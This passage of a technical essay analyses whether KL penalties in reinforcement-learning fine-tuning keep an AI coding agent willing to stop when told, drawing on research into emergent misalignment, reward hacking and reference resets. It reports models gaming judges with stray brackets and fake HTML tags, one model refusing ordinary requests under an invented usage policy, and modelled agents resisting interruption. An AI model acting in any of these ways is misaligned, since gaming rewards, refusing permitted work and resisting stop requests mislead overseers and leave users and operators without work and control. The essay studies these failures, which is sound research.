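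This is the most direct evidence that training on unrelated data can change how a model responds to shutdown. It does not show an agent ignoring a stop request, because the models wrote only a single reply and had no task to continue. Ye and colleagues also suggest a fairly benign explanation. The original model often answered questions about its shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning may simply have made it more willing to engage with those questions.

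Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with side effects, so the 71% doesn't estimate the risk from ordinary training either. Many of the effects were modest, and only 66% of the 540 datasets produced their intended effect again under the same strict test. However, the effects weren't limited to one small model, since 72% of the datasets in the original collection increased their target behaviour in all five other models tested, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

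The training used a standard loss with no KL penalty, so these results show that behaviour can spread but not whether a penalty would have contained it.

### A penalty that limited the spread

Research on emergent misalignment gives a better idea of what a penalty can do. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many unrelated situations. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

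In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty computed only on the training data. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions in the domain of their training data.

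| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by more than 90% in every case, although the training data contained no such questions, so closeness on the training prompts did carry over to them. The penalty also reduced the harmful behaviour the models learned in the training domain, but only by 31% to 62%, so weaker learning probably explains only part of the improvement.

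For deference, a 90% reduction may not be enough. The original model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08% of the time, and the penalised models still did so 5 to 28 times as often. If resistance to interruption rose from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the penalty would have failed for most practical purposes. (These figures come from single training runs and 24 test questions, eight questions in three formats each, so they are rough.)

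The same penalty sometimes blocked useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the symbols for operations such as addition and multiplication swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 30–38% on the three versions with swapped meanings. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level of 0% or 1%. The task required confident answers to which the original model gave low probability, and the penalty for that change was too large for the model to learn them.

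The penalty reduced performance less on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, which the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by interleaving safety data, or mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data. They chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of these examples reduced misalignment on general questions to between 0.3% and 1.5%. The models still learned the behaviour in the training domain as thoroughly as before, as well as the swapped symbols. But they gave incoherent answers to 11% to 15% of general questions, compared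 with about 2% or less under the KL penalty.

The protection may also disappear once a developer removes the penalty. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn just the narrow task, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. A research update on the same project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally because a KL penalty preserved their behaviour outside medicine. Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the later work says that only a little training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. A developer who used a KL penalty in one stage of training and dropped it in the next might lose deference in the same way.

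How easily such changes come and go is still uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples erased emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. After correction for length, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

### How closeness can help without a guarantee

A penalty on training prompts greatly reduced misalignment on other prompts, even though it guarantees nothing about them. There is no guarantee because some change in the weights could alter the response to stop requests while leaving the training responses alone. But when training contains no stop requests, nothing rewards that particular change. Any loss of deference is then a side effect of changes that training makes for other reasons. Many of those changes also alter responses to training prompts, so the penalty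 can limit them.

Models' internal activations provide some evidence for this overlap. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on unrelated evaluation prompts. The result also fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that closeness on a new task was associated with less forgetting of old ones.

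Here is a deliberately simple model of how this might work for deference. Suppose training raises the log-odds of pressing on with ordinary tasks by 1/β, which is what the exact solution gives for a gain of 1. Some fraction of this shift then carries over to stop requests, which never appear in training. If the reference resists 0.1% of the time, the trained policy resists at these rates:

| Fraction of the shift that carries over | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
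|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 0.27% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |

A stronger penalty helps in every row, even though it never applies directly to stop requests. But it doesn't guarantee a low rate, because nobody knows the fraction, which could differ between kinds of request.

The fraction could be negative, in which case training would make the agent more deferential. An agent rewarded for following instructions might well become better at following the instruction to stop. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Rewarding instruction-following reduced harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 10.3%, and training on a mix of tasks reduced them to 20.2%, but a version called "General" gave harmful answers 55.7% of the time.

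A penalty may help a coding agent less than it helped in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. Their models were learning harmful answers that the reference would rarely have written, so the penalty opposed the cause of the misalignment. A coding agent mostly learns to do reliably what the reference already does some of the time. Going from fixing 10% of bugs to fixing all of them adds only 2.3 nats of divergence, and a developer has to allow that much for the training to be useful. If becoming a better programmer also makes the agent less willing to stop, the penalty will largely allow both changes.

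### Measuring drift in either direction

Developers can measure drift on prompts other than the training prompts. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) measures it on a separate set of prompts that represent behaviour worth keeping, using KL(π₀‖π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

For a small change u in the weights, KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π) are nearly equal, since both are approximately ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher information matrix. But when rare behaviour becomes common, KL(π₀‖π) rises much less than the usual measure, KL(π‖π₀), so a low value is weaker evidence that an agent hasn't begun to resist interruption.

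Jung and colleagues use their measure to choose training examples that improve a target skill without much drift elsewhere. How well this works depends on whether improving the skill conflicts with protecting other behaviour. When they trained a model on medical questions, most of the useful examples also affected the protected behaviour. Their method reduced the loss on a test of truthfulness to 0.038, compared with 0.062 to 0.083 for other ways of choosing examples, but accuracy on medical questions improved by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for the others. When they trained a model for emotional support, there was little conflict, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge went up. Stopping on command probably conflicts with finishing tasks more than mathematics does with emotional support, so a developer should expect to give up some task performance to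 preserve stopping.

Jung and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty on the protected prompts to two of the other methods. The penalty reduced drift, usually with some loss of accuracy on the target task. Protection sometimes extended to behaviour the protected prompts didn't cover. For example, the model's score on a test of social bias stayed above its starting level even when the prompts didn't include that test. But they warn that if the prompts leave out some behaviour, the measured drift may be lower than the true drift. Their analysis also assumes small updates, which they say may not hold in reinforcement learning.

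A developer also can't tell from the amount of drift which behaviour has changed. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions and final answers without any reasoning in between. Updating all the weights often improved the target task but weakened reasoning and general abilities. Updating only certain layers on the same data improved the task and preserved those abilities. They argue that for a given amount of drift, the direction in which the weights change determines how good the result is. Likewise, two coding agents could be equally far from their reference on general prompts while only one still stops when told.

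### Adding stop requests to the penalised prompts

The obvious remedy is to compute the penalty on stop requests too. A developer could take recorded sessions, insert a request to stop, and penalise any divergence from the reference policy's response. These prompts should carry no task reward, so that the trained policy gains nothing by resisting and ideally resists exactly as often as the reference policy.

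The developer would also have to include enough stop requests. Their frequency matters in a network with shared weights because one change can improve ordinary tasks and damage deference at the same time. Suppose one penalised prompt in 1,000 is a stop request and β = 0.1. Ignoring every request lowers the average objective by only 0.0007, so a change in the weights that causes this still raises the objective overall if it increases success on ordinary tasks by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If one prompt in ten is a stop request, the increase has to be nearly 8 points. Training might improve the tasks without harming deference, but with only one request in 1,000 prompts, the penalty would do little to favour that outcome.

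The inserted requests should cover the conditions the agent will face in use. Latif and colleagues' experiment suggests varying the system prompt, and the differences between settings in Biyani and colleagues' tests suggest varying the task, the wording and when in the session the request arrives. Later stages of training would need the same prompts, because misalignment spread easily in Soligo and colleagues' work once the penalty was gone.

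Penalizing divergence from the reference on stop requests would also preserve the reference's faults. If the reference ignores many of these requests, mixing in training examples of an agent stopping promptly could improve on it, as could rewarding the policy for stopping.

Closeness on new kinds of interruption would still depend on generalisation, which a developer could measure, for example, by leaving one kind of request, such as an order that cites a production incident, out of the penalised prompts and then testing the trained agent on it. If the agent resisted no more often than the reference did, closeness would have carried over at least to that kind of request. Repeating the test with a different kind left out each time would give a rough idea of how the agent might respond to an interruption nobody had anticipated.

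## How strong the penalty is in current training

A KL penalty can protect deference only if it is strong enough. Many training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use a very small penalty coefficient β or no penalty. Others keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with a newer copy of the model. The penalty in the code can also differ from the one in the written objective.

### Typical values of β

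Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried β values between 0.03 and 0.15 when training small Qwen models to follow instructions (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives 0.05 as the setting in open-instruct, a public training codebase. Training on mathematics and puzzles can use even lower values, such as 0.005 in some runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* and 0.001 in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026).

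If the reference resists one interruption in a thousand, the best policy under the penalty resists half the time once resisting gains this much reward:

| β | Gain that produces 50% resistance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 |

All four values of β are too weak to preserve deference in a coding agent that gains a reward of 1 by continuing when interrupted. At β = 0.05, the agent would resist less than 1% of interruptions only if the reference policy resisted at most one in 48 billion.

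These figures assume that training uses the reward as the developer wrote it, but GRPO rescales it. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Imagine eight responses to a stop request, of which seven stop and earn nothing while one carries on and earns 1. After rescaling, the gap between carrying on and stopping is about 3. If carrying on had earned only 0.01, the gap would still be about 3, so a developer can't protect deference by making the reward for unfinished work small. (Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division.)

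### Recipes without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, drops the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, but learning to reason at length moves a model far anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also omits the penalty in its main experiments. It still runs the reference model alongside the trained one to compute log-probabilities, but doesn't use them in a KL penalty.

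This argument is reasonable for mathematics, where training is meant to move the policy away from the reference. But some departures could still be harmful. For example, a coding agent could learn to reason better and to ignore its operator in the same run.

Some of the best-known open models were also trained without the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues, however, list Kimi K2 among the models that kept the penalty. Kimi K3 failed to comply with at most 3.9% of signed stop requests on each of Biyani and colleagues' three sources. If Lambert is right about Kimi K3, a model trained without a KL penalty can still comply with most stop requests. We don't know whether Kimi K3's developer also rewarded stopping, or how often the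 model stopped before reinforcement learning.

Leaving out the penalty has costs that developers do notice. Lambert and colleagues found that a small one made training collapses less severe in TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, but it also lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. In small experiments in *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO got worse over training without a KL term when reward came only at the end of a task. (That term measured divergence from the policy that had generated the training samples, not from a fixed reference.)

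*APO* (2025), which studied models that process images as well as text, has the result most relevant to deference. Training with a KL penalty slowed learning on the rewarded reasoning tasks but led to consistently better results on general benchmarks. So the penalty preserved some abilities that training didn't reward. This is mildly encouraging for deference, although none of those benchmarks involved a stop request.

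According to Lambert, regularisation is coming back for agents that use tools, but with a different reference model. The newer methods limit how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch of training sessions, which may be only a few updates old. DPPO, for example, ignores the training signal from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. This keeps training stable over long sessions. The instabilities it addresses were absent in TMax sessions of fewer than five turns and increased after ten. But the reference model changes along with the trained one, so nothing pulls the agent back if it becomes slightly less willing to stop with each update.

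### Resetting the reference

Other developers keep the penalty and change the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as training goes on, the KL term increasingly dominates the objective and the model stops improving. To fix this, they replace the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and restart the optimiser. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes the same technique in a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) and says that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps.

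A reset sets the measured divergence back to zero, so the model can move the same distance again. Ackermann and colleagues work out the consequence. If each stage reaches its best policy, then after k stages

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β),

which is the policy that a single stage would produce with a penalty of β/k. Four stages at β = 0.2 are equivalent to one at 0.05.

If an agent gains 0.32 by resisting an interruption and β = 0.2, each stage multiplies the odds of resistance by about five. The table starts from a reference policy that resists 0.1% of the time, and it gives the KL divergence at stop requests.

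| Stage | Trained policy resists | Divergence from previous stage, in nats | Divergence from first reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.25 | 1.99 |

No stage moves far from the one before it. The four divergences add up to only 0.36 nats, less than a fifth of the final policy's distance from the first reference. The same arithmetic applies whenever each training stage starts from the previous stage's result and uses it as the reference.

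Ackermann and colleagues also checked the equivalence in practice, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. A run with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps reached about the same reward after 1,200 steps as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. A developer who saw only the β values would think the first run was much more tightly constrained.

Resets produced clearly better summaries, as scored by a stronger reward model whose preferences the training reward model had learned to predict. With a billion-parameter model, summaries from the best run with resets beat human-written ones 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best run with a fixed reference. Using a lower β from the start, or reducing it over time, did not work as well. Developers therefore have a good reason to use resets and are unlikely to avoid them for the sake of deference.

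They could, however, reset the reference only for ordinary tasks and keep penalizing divergence from the first reference on stop requests inserted into the training prompts. This would reduce task performance only slightly unless learning the tasks itself made the model less likely to stop when asked. Testing the model on stop requests before each reset would also help, because a fivefold rise from 0.1% is much easier to correct than the 38% that comes later.

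### The penalty in code

The objective contains an exact KL divergence, but the code uses an estimate from samples. Two estimators are common. For a sampled token with probability π under the trained policy and π₀ under the reference, they are

k1 = ln(π/π₀) and k3 = π₀/π − 1 + ln(π/π₀).

Both estimators give the correct divergence when averaged over the trained policy's samples. Many developers prefer k3 because it usually varies less from sample to sample.

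But training depends on the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves the objective. An estimator can give the right divergence on average and still produce the wrong gradient. The gradient also depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah and colleagues derived the gradient for all four combinations of estimator and placement, and trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics with each.

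| Estimator | Position | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | correct | stable |
| k1 | loss | zero on average | unstable at some values of β |
| k3 | reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | loss | biased | stable |

When the k1 estimator of the KL divergence is used in the loss, the reference policy has no effect on the gradient. A developer could set β to 1 and see an accurate KL divergence in the training logs, yet have no working penalty to keep the policy close to the reference.

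GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is weak against behaviour that the reference rarely shows. The correct gradient pushes back against a response in proportion to ln(π/π₀), whereas k3 in the loss pushes back in proportion to 1 − π₀/π, which can never exceed 1. When a response has become twice as likely as under the reference, the two values are 0.69 and 0.5. When it has become 500 times as likely, they are 6.2 and 0.998.

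Shah and colleagues point out that k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π₀‖π), for each token. This is the direction that barely penalises a new and rare behaviour. For a single choice between stopping and resisting, training then settles where

(1 − ε)/(1 − ε′) − ε/ε′ = Δ/β.

With ε = 0.001 and a gain of 1, the two versions of the penalty lead to very different rates of resistance:

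| β | Correct gradient | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |

The case for the penalty was strongest around β = 0.5, where a fairly reliable reference produced a fairly reliable agent. With GRPO's usual estimator, the agent would resist half of all interruptions at that setting. At β = 0.1 the estimator does slightly better than the correct penalty, because KL(π₀‖π) discourages a policy from giving up old behaviour entirely, but the agent would still resist 90% of interruptions, too many for the improvement to help an operator.

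Correct gradients also gave better results on ordinary tasks. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. This gives developers a reason to switch that is unrelated to safety. Kezhao Liu and colleagues prove that putting another estimator, k2 = ½(ln(π/π₀))², in the loss also gives the correct gradient.

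These results hold when the current model generates its own training samples. To save time, large runs often use samples from a slightly older version, which biases the gradient in all four combinations. Shah and colleagues found that with these older samples, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still kept training stable at β = 0.005, while training without a penalty became unstable.

It can be hard to find out which version a recipe uses. Kezhao Liu and colleagues say that ProRL puts k2 in the loss, while *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives ProRL the same gradient as GRPO, which would mean k3. Based on the table above, that difference could affect deference as much as a large change in β.

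### Experiments that vary the penalty

Much of the evidence on what different penalties do comes from research on over-optimisation, in which training pushes a learned reward so high that it stops tracking what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies against weaker reward models that imitated it. As training went on, the policies' scores from the weaker models kept rising, while their gold scores eventually fell.

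Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this design with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and they trained smaller Qwen models to predict its scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to get high scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge that doesn't reason before scoring. They tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and no penalty. The Llama model hacked the reward in much the same way every time, scoring well with the judge it trained against and poorly with the gold judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable improvement in gold scores from a KL penalty.

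Their other runs, which had no penalty, show that a model can move far from the original policy. The Llama model, trained against a judge that reasons before scoring, learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that banned them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When asked for an essay on habits for success, it replied that the rules forbade writing text, and the gold judge gave this reply a high score. The original model would almost never have written such a reply, but the trained model used this strategy systematically.

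Ackermann and colleagues found a penalty more useful. They trained Qwen models on school mathematics and used either a fixed rule or a small language model to check the answers. They set β to 0.05. The table gives true accuracy after training; before training, it was 3.0% for the smaller model and 37.5% for the larger.

| Answers checked by | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
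|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, models learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model ended up getting almost everything wrong. The penalty prevented most of this in the larger model but did little in the smaller one. When a fixed rule, which is harder to fool, replaced the judge, the penalty lowered accuracy or made no real difference.

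One plausible reason a penalty helped here and not in Yixin Liu and colleagues' experiment is that a mathematics problem has a correct answer, and giving it also earns a high score. If honest work scores nearly as well as fooling the judge, even a modest penalty can make honest work the better option. An essay has no single correct answer that reliably earns top marks. An interrupted agent is closer to this less favorable case, because stopping earns nothing unless the developer has chosen to reward it.

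### When the reference is worse than the trained policy

A strong penalty can also undo an improvement. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the correct answer to each problem and one planted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong.

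When each planted answer counted as correct on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were planted to about 2.5%. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so the 63 problems where a planted answer earned no reward outweighed the one where it did. A penalty with β = 0.3 brought the share back to the reference's 13% and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Most of this loss comes from the return of the planted answers, since a model with 13% of its accepted answers wrong can be at most 87% accurate.

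The effect reversed when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. Under GRPO without a penalty, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 66 percentage points. A strong enough penalty should also limit this rise, because the policy that maximizes the penalized reward keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the reference policy.

Deference seems closer to this second case. In ordinary training, carrying on with the task earns reward in nearly every session, and stop requests are rare. If weights are shared, those sessions could also push the agent towards carrying on after a stop request. A penalty would then oppose the change, provided it applied to stop requests or something closely related. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues planted the errors themselves, the answers were two digits long, and the direction of the effect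 sometimes depended on the size of the training steps.

### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

The last column of the mathematics table comes from gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues propose as a replacement for the KL penalty. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective, which favours regions where a small change to the weights hardly changes the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that true quality varies smoothly between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably a mistake by the reward model. One such peak occurs when an odd bracket raises a failing answer's score to a perfect one.

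The method did better than a KL penalty in all four mathematics comparisons and when the researchers trained models to follow instructions. A 3-billion-parameter model's responses beat the reference responses 59.2% of the time with the method, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The theory assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. The researchers also warn that the method could favour a reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

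The reward for finishing a task after a stop request could well be flat, with no sharp peak, because the tests really do pass, and they pass for many slightly different versions of the work. Gradient regularisation would then do little to discourage this behaviour, and it doesn't compare the model with a reference that used to stop. A developer who replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularisation could get a model that games its reward less but is no more likely to stop.

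### From reward hacking to deference

All these experiments measured reward hacking or task performance, not whether a model stops when told. They are still relevant because the penalty works the same way on a model that fools its judge and one that ignores its operator. Each earns more reward by doing something the reference seldom did. If a weight of 0.1 couldn't keep a model from fooling its judge, we shouldn't expect it to keep an agent from ignoring stop requests when training regularly rewards the agent for doing so.

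The comparison is too pessimistic for an agent that meets few stop requests in training, or none. Yixin Liu and colleagues' model could earn reward by hacking on every prompt, for up to 1,200 training steps, whereas such an agent might never be rewarded for resisting a stop request. Its deference would depend on side effects of other training, for which Kaczér and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment are a better guide. A gold score is also a coarse measure of the penalty's effect, because it averages the quality of whole responses. A penalty could keep one rare behaviour rare without changing the score.

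Reward hacking is also harder to correct than resistance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, nobody can identify them from its verdicts, even with a complete record of training. No method that relies on this record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. The paper proposes auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct training. Such an audit is much easier for typed stop requests.
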